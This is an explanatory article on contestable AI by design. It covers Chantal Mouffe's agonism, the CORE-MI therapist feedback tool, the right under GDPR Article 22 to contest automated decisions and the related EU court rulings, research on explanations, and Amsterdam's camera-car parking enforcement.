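# Contestable AI by Design and Agonistic Conflict

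## Contestability, agonism and the 2017 feedback tool for therapists

Contestable AI by design is an approach to building AI systems so that people can dispute what they do. It applies mainly to systems that make decisions about people or help officials and managers make them. Its supporters want developers to plan ways to dispute the system from the start and keep them open for as long as it runs, instead of adding an appeal procedure at the end. The approach draws on research in human-computer interaction and law. Some supporters also base it on agonism, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's view that conflict in a democracy is permanent and needs legitimate outlets.

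In Houston, Texas, for example, the school district evaluated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical method for predicting pupils' academic growth, and in several cases used the results to end teachers' contracts. Twelve teachers and their union went to court and successfully argued that they could not "meaningfully challenge" the dismissals because the private company that designed EVAAS kept its code and methodology as trade secrets (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, *Designing for Contestation*, 2019).

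The teachers faced a system without contestability. A contestable system is open and responsive to dispute by people, both during its design and after a decision. Being open to dispute does little if nobody responds. In a survey summarised by Lyons and colleagues, Sarah Myers West questioned 519 users of social media platforms, most of which let people appeal when the platform removed their content. Among the 230 who had appealed, some found no instructions, and others got no reply or could not reach a person. Another 245 had not appealed, in some cases because they expected no response. Such an appeal process is hardly a channel, if a channel means a standing procedure that takes in disagreement, answers it and can change something.

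A Houston teacher might have disputed one output, her own rating, say because the records credited her with another teacher's pupils. She might have accepted the arithmetic but objected to the rule behind it, arguing that growth in test scores is a poor measure of teaching. Or she might have objected to using any such system to decide dismissals, and evidence that would settle a dispute about her rating may be of no use in settling that one.

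Policy documents do not always cover all of this. In 2019 an Australian government discussion paper on AI ethics proposed that people be able to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm", which leaves out its decision rules. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 of the public submissions that followed. Some submitters asked the government to extend the principle to an algorithm's design, including its training data and decision rules, though a number of them doubted that individuals could challenge anything so complex and opaque.

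Meanwhile, an automated system in Australia showed on a large scale what can happen when people can contest only outputs. For four years the government used the system, known as robo-debt, to match welfare payments against tax returns and send people notices of debt. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, which overturned debts for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it. Only after a class action did the government concede that the system was unlawful and agree to refund the money. By then, as Lyons and colleagues point out, many people had paid without contesting anything.

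### Mouffe's agonism

Mouffe's *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000) starts from the claim that some conflicts have no rational solution, because the values at stake cannot all be reconciled. For example, two people can agree on every fact about a welfare system and still disagree about whether the state should treat its citizens that way. Mouffe calls this dimension of human relations antagonism and thinks that no institution will ever remove it.

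Mouffe's reason, given in the interview published as *Agonistic Representative Democracy in Europe*, is that political subjects are always collective. In her view, a person who acts politically acts as part of an "us", and there is no "us" without a "them". Shared feeling holds such groups together at least as much as interest or argument does. The difference between groups is usually harmless, but it turns antagonistic when one side comes to see the other as a threat to its existence, and so as an enemy to destroy.

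For Mouffe, the task of democratic politics is to turn enemies into adversaries, people whose ideas we fight but whose right to defend those ideas we accept. She calls struggle between adversaries agonism and struggle between enemies antagonism. She also distinguishes adversaries from the mere competitors of liberal theory. Adversaries do not settle their differences by discussion, and changing sides is more like a conversion than losing a debate. Compromises happen, but she regards them as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation".

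Adversaries need to share what Mouffe calls a "conflictual consensus". They share an allegiance to liberty and equality for all, but disagree about what those values mean and who belongs to the "all". They also accept the procedures through which they fight. In *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe reserves the category of enemy for those who reject this consensus altogether.

Mouffe uses the remaining term, hegemony, to describe how every social order rests on power and arose by excluding other possible orders, though people eventually come to see it as natural. Agonistic struggle is over that order itself. For Mouffe, an official who describes a procedure as simply neutral or technical is covering up a choice that others could have made differently.

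This is also why Mouffe disagrees with deliberative democrats such as John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, who hold that a political decision is legitimate when free and equal people could reach it by impartial reasoning. They know that real debates fall short of this ideal, but Habermas attributes the shortfall to practical obstacles, such as people's attachment to their own interests, and keeps the ideal as a guide. Mouffe replies that the obstacles are not practical. Following Wittgenstein, she argues that people can follow a procedure together only if they already share many habits and judgements. Procedures therefore carry substantive commitments from the beginning, and the particular ways of life that Habermas treats as impediments to pure discussion make any discussion possible. She also warns that when leaders present a decision as the outcome of reason, the losing side has no legitimate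 way to oppose it, and its anger may return in forms that democratic institutions cannot handle.

A deliberative democrat can answer that an ideal can guide practice even if nobody ever reaches it, and that Mouffe's own shared principles and accepted procedures look rather like a consensus that somebody will have to defend with reasons. In an interview with Oppelt (2014) for *Thinking the World Politically*, Mouffe said that presuppositions like hers "cannot be proven", and she defended them by what they help one to understand, such as right-wing populism.

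In the same interview, which deals with her book *Agonistics* (2013), Mouffe criticises a rival agonist, Bonnie Honig, for reducing agonism to "an ongoing contestation over issues or identities". Mouffe thinks people must also join their demands together and build different institutions, and that they should do so by engaging with existing institutions rather than walking away from them. Her theory therefore leaves room for designers of procedures, and the 2000 paper calls for "channels" through which collective passions can find expression. Groups as well as individuals would have to be able to use these channels, and the dispute would have to be about real alternatives, with some chance that the losing view prevails later. A procedure that processes complaints one at a time may meet none of these conditions, however fair it is.

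### A tool that scores therapists

Tad Hirsch, a professor of design, and his colleagues were working on a narrower problem when they proposed contestability as a design principle in *Designing Contestability* (2017). They were developing CORE-MI, software that evaluates how psychotherapists practise motivational interviewing. In this style of counselling, the therapist helps clients find their own reasons for changing a habit such as drinking.

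CORE-MI works from a recording of a session. *It's hard to argue with a computer* (Hirsch, Soma and Merced, 2018) reports a later trial of the tool, in which machine learning labelled the counselor's speech as adherent or non-adherent to the method. Open questions and reflections, in which the counselor restates what the client has said, count as adherent, while unsolicited advice and confrontational statements count as non-adherent. The software uses these labels to calculate scores, including an adherence score (the ratio of adherent to non-adherent behaviour) and a global rating of the session's "spirit".

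Counselors receive the scores as feedback on the quality of their own work. Those who tried the tool thought it especially useful for people still working towards certification, according to Northeastern University (2018), where Hirsch teaches. But Hirsch and his colleagues worried in 2017 that an organisation could use the system "as a blunt assessment tool". If a clinic or certifying body took the scores at face value, a bad one could count against a counselor's certification or job without anyone having listened to the recording.

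Lyons and colleagues list four design strategies that the 2017 paper offers against this. The first in a system's life is to improve the model's accuracy through testing, so that there are fewer errors to dispute. By 2018 the model agreed with a human expert about 90 percent of the time, which is good for feedback but less reassuring for decisions about employment. The figure measures agreement with a trained rater, not whether clients got better.

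Legibility is the strategy that most helps a counselor with a grievance. The designers wanted the system to explain its results, show its confidence in them, and let users trace an output back to its sources. A counselor can dispute a total much more easily when she can see the remarks it was based on.

Hirsch and his colleagues also proposed training users, since someone who does not know what a confidence score means cannot make much of it. Their remaining strategy is to keep monitoring the system after it goes into use, to expose systemic faults that no single user would notice. According to Lyons and colleagues, all four strategies rest on the idea that people whom the system's output might affect should have a chance to correct errors and record their disagreement with the system.

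In an invented example, a counselor receives a low adherence score for a session in which the software counted 30 adherent remarks and 10 non-adherent ones, a ratio of 3. She traces the score and finds that four of the ten non-adherent remarks were labelled as unsolicited advice, although the client had asked her what to do. Without those four labels, the ratio would be 30 to 6, or 5. She records her disagreement and her reason. If other counselors have made the same complaint, the people who monitor the system may see that the model fails to recognise requests for advice, and they may retrain it. Her supervisor may also read her note beside the score.

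Both of those steps depend on goodwill. None of the four strategies, as Lyons and colleagues list them, specifies who must answer a recorded disagreement, by when, or whether the old score stands in the meantime. The example is also an easy case, because the software misapplied its own rule. If the counselor had given advice that nobody asked for, and believed it was right for this client, she would be disagreeing with motivational interviewing as a standard of good therapy. She could record that disagreement too, but retraining the model to match expert raters more closely would not help her, because the raters apply the same standard. She would have to take an objection to machine scoring itself to her employer by some other route.

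There is some evidence on how counselors respond to the tool, but less on how they dispute it. In the 2018 trial, Hirsch and colleagues had 10 novice and 11 experienced counselors each deliver a mock session. Northeastern University reports that the counselors found the technology accurate and useful and trusted it highly. The paper's title comes from a remark by one of them. Because there were no real clients and no jobs at stake, the trial could not show what counselors do when a score harms them. Their trust is also a problem for contestable design, since people who assume the computer is right will not use a way to object. Lyons and colleagues similarly argue that it may not occur to people that an algorithmic decision is wrong if they regard technology as more objective than human judgement.

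Automated feedback has since spread to live training with chatbots. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training*, a proof-of-concept study available by 2025, found the feedback mostly accurate. By 2026 a scoping review, *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*, had warned that better scores on a simulated task do not prove better results for clients, and that one study had used AI both to give the feedback and to assess the improvement. A trainee in such a study would have even less basis for contesting a score than the counselors of 2018, whose software was at least checked against a human rater.

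### Experts and decision subjects

In CORE-MI, the therapist being assessed is the person who can contest the assessment. She is both an expert in what the software is used to assess and what the literature calls a decision subject, a person about whom an AI system makes or supports a decision. Few people are both; a loan applicant is not an expert in credit scoring, and most welfare recipients could not have audited robo-debt. The client, whose treatment is the purpose of the assessment, has no part in the procedure. A client who felt lectured throughout a session that scored well has no way to record this, although it bears directly on whether the score is any good.

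Agonism is not part of the 2017 argument as Lyons and colleagues present it. Hirsch and his colleagues want contestability because models make mistakes and employers may misuse the results. Someone could accept both reasons without having heard of Mouffe, or while siding with Habermas. The tool treats disagreement as information about where the model may have gone wrong. It does not treat therapists as a group with a rival idea of good therapy.

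In their 2019 paper, Lyons and colleagues distinguished "designing for contestability" from "designing for contestation". The first covers work like that of Hirsch and his colleagues, in which expert users explore a system and correct it so that it produces better decisions. The second is giving decision subjects a way to appeal. An appeal need not involve interacting with the system, and for some decisions it may be inappropriate to let the person affected do so. By 2021 Lyons and colleagues were using "contestability" for the ability to contest, appeal or challenge algorithmic decisions in general, which covers both experts and decision subjects.

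An expert user wants access to the system's workings, while a decision subject needs to know that a decision was made, get reasons she can use, and find a reviewer with the power to decide again. Lyons and colleagues took their model for this from Australian administrative law, which lets a person with standing request a statement of reasons setting out the findings of fact and the evidence for them. They then asked what such a statement would look like for an algorithm, and whether an algorithmic review of an algorithm's decision would produce the same decision again.

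## The GDPR right to contest an automated decision

CORE-MI's designers could propose ways for therapists to object to a score, but nothing obliged an employer to consider the objection. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, has given people in the European Union a legal right to contest some automated decisions.

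Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman's online loan application. Article 22 covers the refusal if it rests "solely" on automated processing. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as her finances. If a loan officer with the authority to decide otherwise really considers her application, the decision is no longer solely automated. It still counts as solely automated if an employee just routinely clicks "confirm", according to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018.

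The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect them "similarly significantly". A recital, one of the non-binding explanations that precede the regulation's articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A bank may still automate such a decision in three situations: when the decision is necessary for a contract with her, when EU or national law authorises it, or when she has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on the contract or on her consent, Article 22(3) requires it to give her at least the right to obtain human intervention from the bank, express her point of view and contest the decision.

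Article 22(3) does not apply when a law authorises the decision. That law must contain its own "suitable measures", but only the recital suggests that these should include a right to challenge the decision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that the safeguards "may include" human intervention. This gap in protection matters most for public AI (AI that public bodies use to support, augment or automate decisions) because welfare and tax offices usually act under a statute.

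The right to contest would add little if it only repeated the other two safeguards. A bank could provide human intervention by having an employee reread the file and confirm the refusal, and it could let the woman express her view in a comment box that nobody answers. Emre Bayamlıoğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), calls contestation the "backbone" of Article 22 and reads it as a guarantee of due process. A person has to know the facts and rules behind a decision to contest it, so the right implies a duty of transparency. Claudio Sarra's *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (2020) treats contesting as a dialectical exchange, in which each side has to answer the other's arguments. On these readings, the bank must answer the woman's objection as well as review the decision.

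The regulation itself does not go that far. It gives the bank a month to tell her what it has done about her request, but does not set a standard for judging her challenge or specify whether the refusal stands in the meantime. The human intervenes "on the part of the controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, so the bank's own staff may hear the case. She can also complain to a data protection authority or go to court, but both would consider whether the bank complied with the GDPR, not whether it should have lent her the money.

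In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban call the right "barely articulated". They classify contestation procedures by whether the law sets precise rules or a broad standard, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also a substantive right. Article 22 is a broad standard that organisations must fill in. American law on disputed credit card charges, by contrast, sets deadlines for both sides and stops the card company from collecting the disputed amount while it investigates. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people will accept the authority of AI systems only if they can get an impartial review, with remedies that correct the rules as well as the outcomes. Article 22 does not require an impartial reviewer or any change to the rules.

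### Two credit scores before the Court of Justice

Because lenders often buy their scores from a credit agency, a customer who was refused credit used to have nobody to challenge. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender turned down an applicant after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld the details as a trade secret and said that the lenders made the decisions.

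The EU Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 when the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the lender usually would not have the information to give one. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so people are protected without having to invoke it. It left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

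After SCHUFA, a credit score falls under Article 22 even when a loan officer is involved, if the officer draws "strongly" on it. The Court did not quantify "strongly", so lenders and agencies can still argue about how much weight a score carried.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what a credit agency must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because her creditworthiness was too low according to an automated assessment. The GDPR's article on access to personal data entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex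 formula would not, since she could not be expected to understand it.

The agency cannot refuse simply by invoking trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the customer's interest against the company's. The Court connected the explanation to Article 22(3), reasoning that people need it to express their view and contest the decision effectively.

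A refused customer can therefore ask the agency for her data, her score and a clear explanation of how the data led to the score. She can have wrong data corrected. If the scoring is based on a contract or her consent, she can also demand that a person review the score and consider her objection. However, the judgments do not entitle her to the loan or the phone contract, and they set no criteria for when her objection should succeed.

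### The law in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new wording would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It would also have allowed a company to treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken the same decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning a general ban. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that the Commission had said it did not intend to weaken protections.

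*The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that the change to Article 22 was "no longer present" in a draft of the member states' first compromise text. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). Until the two institutions agree on a text, Article 22 applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

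The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The general restriction on significant automated decisions now applies mainly to those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations may fully automate other significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for processing data, but they must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. British organisations can automate more than before, but the right to contest no longer depends on whether they relied on a contract or on consent.

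Under the UK rules, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". *Article 22A*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The approach is similar to that in SCHUFA, since both consider how much the score influenced the decision, beyond whether a human was formally involved.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person ask the organisation using a high-risk AI system for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision need not be solely automated, and the Act classes assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. But Article 86 contains no right to contest, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the explanation. It also depends on the Act's high-risk category, and the EU has postponed the rules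 for high-risk systems through amendments that, as Cornelißen notes, have been in force since July 2026, so for now a refused borrower will get more from the GDPR.

### Does an explanation give grounds for a challenge?

In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court assumed that customers who understand a score can contest it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examined this assumption mathematically in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They proved what a person can and cannot infer from the usual kinds of explanation, but did not study real customers or lenders.

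In their model, *y* is 1 if an applicant would repay a loan and 0 if she would not. The bank cannot observe *y* in advance, so it looks at her features *x*, such as her income and debts. The true probability that someone with these features repays is *p(x)*. The bank wants to lend when *p(x)* is above a threshold *τ*, set by how much risk of error it accepts. In practice it has only a model's estimate of *p*, written *p̂*, and the features on file, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes. It therefore lends when *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*.

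A refusal can then be wrong in two ways. It is "normatively contestable" if the applicant would have repaid, and "epistemically contestable" if *p(x)* is above *τ*, meaning her true features qualified her for a loan under the bank's own threshold.

Suppose the bank tells a refused applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned 50 euros more a month. The Court suggested that this kind of counterfactual explanation might be enough. She replies that two people so alike should get the same answer. Even if she is right, this shows only that the bank would be wrong about one of them, and the mistake may be approving the imaginary applicant with the higher income. Her argument also doesn't hold in every case. A bank can justifiably treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, since only the 18-year-old can legally take out the loan.

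Two other popular techniques, LIME and Anchors, also fail to show that the applicant's own decision was wrong. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs around her case to estimate which way each feature pushes the result. If asking for a larger loan seems to raise her chances, something is probably wrong, but this shows at most that the model's estimate is off somewhere near her case. Anchors identifies features that are enough to hold the decision steady among similar cases. When an anchor conflicts with what a person rightly regards as sufficient reason for approval, some decision nearby is wrong, but it may not be hers. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most predictive models make errors somewhere.

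They then describe three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The simplest is an error in the applicant's data. If she can prove her true income, and the model approves her once the bank corrects the figure, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without doubting its own model. To find such errors, she needs to see her data and run the model with other values, which they call "what-if" access.

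She might also have evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The paper proves that, for an ideal predictor, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But banks have no ideal predictor for whatever documents a customer sends in, and she would have to explain why her documents should change the result.

The remaining kind is disagreement between models that perform about equally well overall but differ on individual people. Developers can usually train many such models. If 60 out of 100 would refuse the applicant and 40 would approve her, at least 40 are wrong whichever answer is correct, so a model drawn at random has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be told this figure. But this lower bound is the smaller of the two shares, so it can never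 exceed 50 percent. Disagreement alone therefore cannot show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right, so it is a better reason to reconsider a decision than to reverse it.

In their view, the GDPR arguably already gives people access to all of this. The right to express a point of view would cover new evidence, and the right to an explanation would cover what-if queries and the figure for disagreement. *Dun & Bradstreet* supports part of that reading, since the Court mentioned the effect of different data. But it did not require any company to let customers query its model.

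In all of these challenges, the applicant holds the bank to its own principles. An applicant who thinks the threshold is too strict, or who objects to a model that reproduces past discrimination, has a different kind of dispute. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such disputes are legitimate but do not address them.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, do include discrimination. They define contestability as the provision of information that a decision subject can use as grounds for demanding that the organisation revoke its decision. They call this much narrower than the account in the 2022 design framework by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, which also covers protection against illegitimate and unjust systems. They treat whether an organisation should use a model at all as a separate question, because someone disputing her own result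 needs different information from someone assessing a model for a whole population. They leave it to experts and institutions to show that the model is reliable. Under their definition, an objection to the model itself does not count as contesting.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers screened out through a personality test. He needed to know that he would have been offered an interview with a better test score. But many counterfactuals are true at once, and an employer could truthfully have told him that he would have succeeded with more work experience. Organisations can choose whichever explanation suits them, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". Providing every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical, because a combination of characteristics may have led to the rejection, and even three suspect characteristics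 produce seven combinations to check.

Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find clerical errors. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, she will notice only if the explanation happens to mention that ratio. It would be easier for the bank to show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from case workers who know the field, the law and the statistics. They limit the questions because unlimited queries could reveal other people's data or allow someone to reconstruct the model. They admit that case workers cost money. To trigger a review, the evidence has to show a serious possibility of error, which is less than a reversal would require. That standard suits the disagreement between models described above.

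The two papers differ over the relationship between the parties. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank and a creditworthy applicant both want the right decision, and they leave conflicts of interest to future work. Huang and Grote call the relationship adversarial, because an organisation that admits an error may lose trust or face liability. Their account seems closer to what happened in the two court cases, where people had to sue for an explanation. But a conflict over individual decisions is still very different from the struggle between political adversaries that Mouffe describes.

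Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation from several disciplines for *"Two Means to an End Goal"* (2026). They asked what the experts would advise a decision subject and a public agency in a case of AI-supported welfare allocation. From the answers, they distinguished descriptive explanations of how a system reached a decision from normative explanations of why the decision is justified. A claimant can use a descriptive explanation to find a wrong income figure, but she needs a normative one to argue that the rule is unfair.

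The experts interviewed also distinguished judicial from non-judicial channels, and individual from collective action. Article 22 gives the right to contest to each person individually, although another article of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain on their behalf. Interviews with fourteen experts can show which distinctions a good procedure has to respect, but not whether claimants would use the procedure.

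### From the single decision back to the design

Agonism entered this debate through law before designers took it up. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, which circulated in 2017 and appeared in 2019, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt called for "agonistic machine learning". She started from the choices developers make in building a model, such as which data to use, what to predict and which errors to tolerate. Each choice involves trade-offs, so developers can always model the same person in more than one way, and no one can claim that a model shows who that person really is.

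Hildebrandt wanted the people affected by machine learning to be involved in the research design and to learn how the models work, so that alternative ways of representing people could compete. She did not conclude that organisations should give up machine learning. A lender that predicts default from spending patterns, for instance, might have to consider a model based on years of on-time rent payments. A borrower could then dispute the way the lender scores people as well as her own score. Like Mouffe, Hildebrandt refuses to treat any one way of ordering things as neutral, but competition between models does not by itself create the political groups on which Mouffe's theory depends.

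Lawyers usually understood the human intervention in Article 22(3) as a review after the decision. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Marco Almada argued that this is too late to deal with problems that developers built into the system. Almada called for contestability by design, in which organisations give people ways to intervene while a system is still under development. The GDPR offers this some support, since it already requires organisations to build data protection into their systems from the start. But the safeguards in Article 22(3) apply only once a decision has been made, so Almada's proposal is stronger as a demand on designers than as a claim an individual could take to court.

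## The 2022 design framework and Amsterdam's camera cars

Almada and several other researchers had made practical recommendations for contestable AI, but these were scattered across papers on law, ethics and computer science. In 2022 Kars Alfrink, a design researcher at Delft University of Technology, and three colleagues gathered them into a design framework. They searched a database for papers from 2016 to 2021 that mentioned AI, design and some word for dispute. They discarded papers that used "contest" to mean a competition, followed up the references in the rest, and kept those that described something designers or organisations could do. They then grouped similar passages into themes, a method called thematic analysis, and mapped how the themes related.

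The framework has five features that a system should have. Some of them are for human controllers, the staff who operate the system for an organisation and can review or override its output. (In the GDPR, by contrast, the "controller" is the organisation itself.)

| Feature | Who uses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers, to constrain the system | Limit what the system can do alone, for example by running its decisions past a second, outside system and sending disagreements to a human |
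| Interactive control | Mainly human controllers, sometimes decision subjects | Lets people correct or override an output, or add context that the data lack |
| Explanations | Mainly decision subjects, also human controllers | Tell people how the system reached a decision and why the organisation thinks it a good one |
| Human review and intervention requests | Decision subjects and third parties acting for them | Bring in a reviewer who can change the decision |
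| Tools for scrutiny | Decision subjects and third parties | Document the whole system, including how developers built it and how well it performs |

The six practices are mainly for developers.

| Practice | Stage | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante safeguards | Planning what the system is for | Assessing likely harms and making contestability a condition for accepting the system |
| Agonistic approaches to machine learning (ML) development | Planning, design and collection of training data | Letting affected people dispute how the system will model them |
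| Quality assurance during development | Building and testing | Getting feedback from affected people while there is still time to make changes |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Operation | Monitoring for unfair results and using appeals as feedback on the system |
| Risk mitigation | All stages | Teaching users and decision subjects what the system can and cannot do |
| Third-party oversight | All stages | Giving regulators and civil society groups access, in confidence if necessary |

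The framework sets a higher standard for human review than the GDPR does. Reviewers need enough authority and information to reach a different decision, and they have to respond to the decision subject's arguments. People should also be able to appeal as a group, and organisations could publish past appeals so that people can find others in the same position. Decision subjects should get both an explanation and a justification based on some norm outside the system.

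### Arguing over how a system models people

Agonism enters the framework when developers choose their data and decide what to model. The people the system will affect take part in those choices, bringing out conflicting values and arguing with the developers about which ones the system should favour. Hildebrandt's competing models of the same person belong at this stage. As Almada wanted, people can object before the system has harmed anyone.

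A city cannot argue with every driver, so the framework suggests recruiting people as for jury duty, setting up a board of volunteers or elected representatives, or working with organisations that represent those affected. Organisers also have to address differences in power, or participants may have little influence on the design. Because a single consultation can easily become a formality, developers and decision subjects should keep arguing as the system changes, and any settlement stays open to challenge.

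Parking enforcement is one example of what they might argue about. Many Dutch municipalities use camera cars to read number plates and check whether someone has paid to park. But a disabled person's parking card is a paper card that belongs to a person, not a vehicle. Staff who review the photos may not see it behind the windscreen, so cardholders can get fines they do not owe, according to *Inzet van scanauto’s voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. If cardholders had taken part in the design, they could have objected to using the number plate to stand for the person who parks. One settlement would be to link the card to a plate. Since 2024, an app has let cardholders link up to three plates, but it requires the government's digital login, so people who struggle online would have good reason to reopen the dispute.

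The Delft researchers think such conflict is sometimes desirable because it can improve the system. Participants can disagree about some design choices as long as they agree on the procedures for settling disagreements. Developers might excuse careless work on the grounds that people can dispute it later, so the researchers propose making developers account for the decisions that led to a dispute.

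The framework is based on a small number of academic papers, many of which proposed measures that nobody had tested. The researchers had not validated the framework either, and they gave no directions for applying it. They expected it to suit local government services, but not lethal autonomous weapons, where the stakes are extreme, or shared control of self-driving cars, where there is no time for a dispute.

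### Parking enforcement in Amsterdam

In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) used Amsterdam's camera cars to explore what the framework would mean for a public service. The city uses these cars to enforce parking rules, and people have plenty of time to dispute a parking fine.

An officer drives the car through paid parking areas while its cameras photograph number plates. Software reads each plate and looks it up in a national parking register. If the register shows no permit or payment, the driver has five minutes from the scan to pay. After that, an inspector from the company that runs the system for the city looks at four photos. The inspector checks that the software read the plate correctly and looks for exceptional circumstances, such as a driver who is unloading or waiting at a traffic light. If the inspector is unsure, a colleague goes to the spot by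 scooter. Otherwise the case goes to the municipal tax office, which looks up the vehicle's owner and sends the fine. The owner has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photos, with bystanders and other plates made unrecognisable.

Because a human looks at the photos, the fine is probably not a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the driver's right to object comes from Dutch administrative law instead.

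The original system did not include the human review or the website. According to *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024), the city added both after the cars were on the road, because only then did it realise that some circumstances might justify an exemption. The opinion piece *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology* (Alfrink, 2023) partly credits the city's vocal residents for these additions. Amsterdam therefore added contestability as a repair after deployment, which contestability by design is supposed to make unnecessary.

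### One fine and five loops

Alfrink and colleagues interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI, and used their accounts to draw a model of how people can contest public AI. The model is based on the ordinary democratic process. Residents elect a council and, indirectly, its executive. The council and executive make policy, developers turn the policy into software, and the software and city staff together make decisions about residents. Five loops, labelled L1 to L5, run in the opposite direction.

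Suppose a driver stops to deliver a washing machine, and a camera car passes while she is upstairs. The photos show an empty car, and nobody has paid for parking, so she gets a fine.

The driver can appeal (L1). She looks at the photos on the website and sends in the delivery note, and the city cancels the fine. Only this loop can get her money back, but her appeal changes nothing for the next driver who delivers a washing machine in that street.

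She could also take part in developing the system (L2). She and other delivery drivers might ask for a second scan a few minutes after the first, so that reviewers can see whether someone is unloading. That would protect drivers who never appeal. But developers work from a policy that others have set, so they cannot decide how long a driver may unload or whether the city should use cameras to fine people at all.

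For that, she would have to take part in making policy (L3), the only loop where she can directly dispute the rule itself or the use of camera cars. This loop also takes the most effort, since she has to persuade people who may never have had such a fine.

The remaining loops draw on many appeals at once. If 200 drivers win appeals over unloading, someone who monitors the appeals can tell the developers that the photos often fail to show it (L4), which no driver could have known from her own case. The monitor can also inform policymakers (L5). The software and the reviewers may have done exactly what the rules required, and the problem may be a street without a loading bay, which the city can fix but better software cannot. Unlike L3, L5 would let the city learn this from people who appealed only to get their money back.

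Alfrink and colleagues recommend all five loops for public AI. They found that Amsterdam concentrated on individual appeals and on participation in developing systems, and that most of this participation had no influence on policy.

### A film about a car that looks for rubbish

The contestable camera car in the study is fictional. Alfrink and colleagues hired a filmmaker and made a video of just under two minutes about a car that detects rubbish, an idea they took from an Amsterdam pilot project. They used speculative design, which depicts a possible future technology so that people can discuss it before anyone builds it.

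In the film, some residents feel spied on and avoid public spaces. The software also mistakes other objects for rubbish, and an outdated model sends the collectors to the wrong places. Residents read an explanation, contact the city, discuss their concern with an official and get a decision. The city then writes the car's purpose on its side, removes personal data from images before sending them, has a person check the images and updates the model regularly. The film gives viewers a procedure to react to, but it doesn't show that the procedure works, because the same people scripted the complaints and the city's responses.

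The researchers showed the film to the 17 civil servants between May and September 2022 and asked what would stand in the way of such a system. They sorted the answers into 13 challenges under three themes. Five concern participation: what citizens know and can do, how they reach the city, whether their feedback gets to developers, who reports problems, and who takes part. Three concern democracy: council control, outside oversight, and dispute resolution. The other five concern the city's organisation: its fragmented departments, its systems for tracing and monitoring decisions, its staff's knowledge of AI, its contracts with suppliers, and its time and money.

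Several officials spoke of "reporting inequality", meaning that some residents are more able and inclined than others to report problems. Affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often than disadvantaged ones and get better service as a result. The pilot that inspired the film was partly meant to correct this, since a camera records the rubbish in every street it passes, whether or not anyone complains. If residents can contest the camera's results, those who used to complain the most may regain their advantage.

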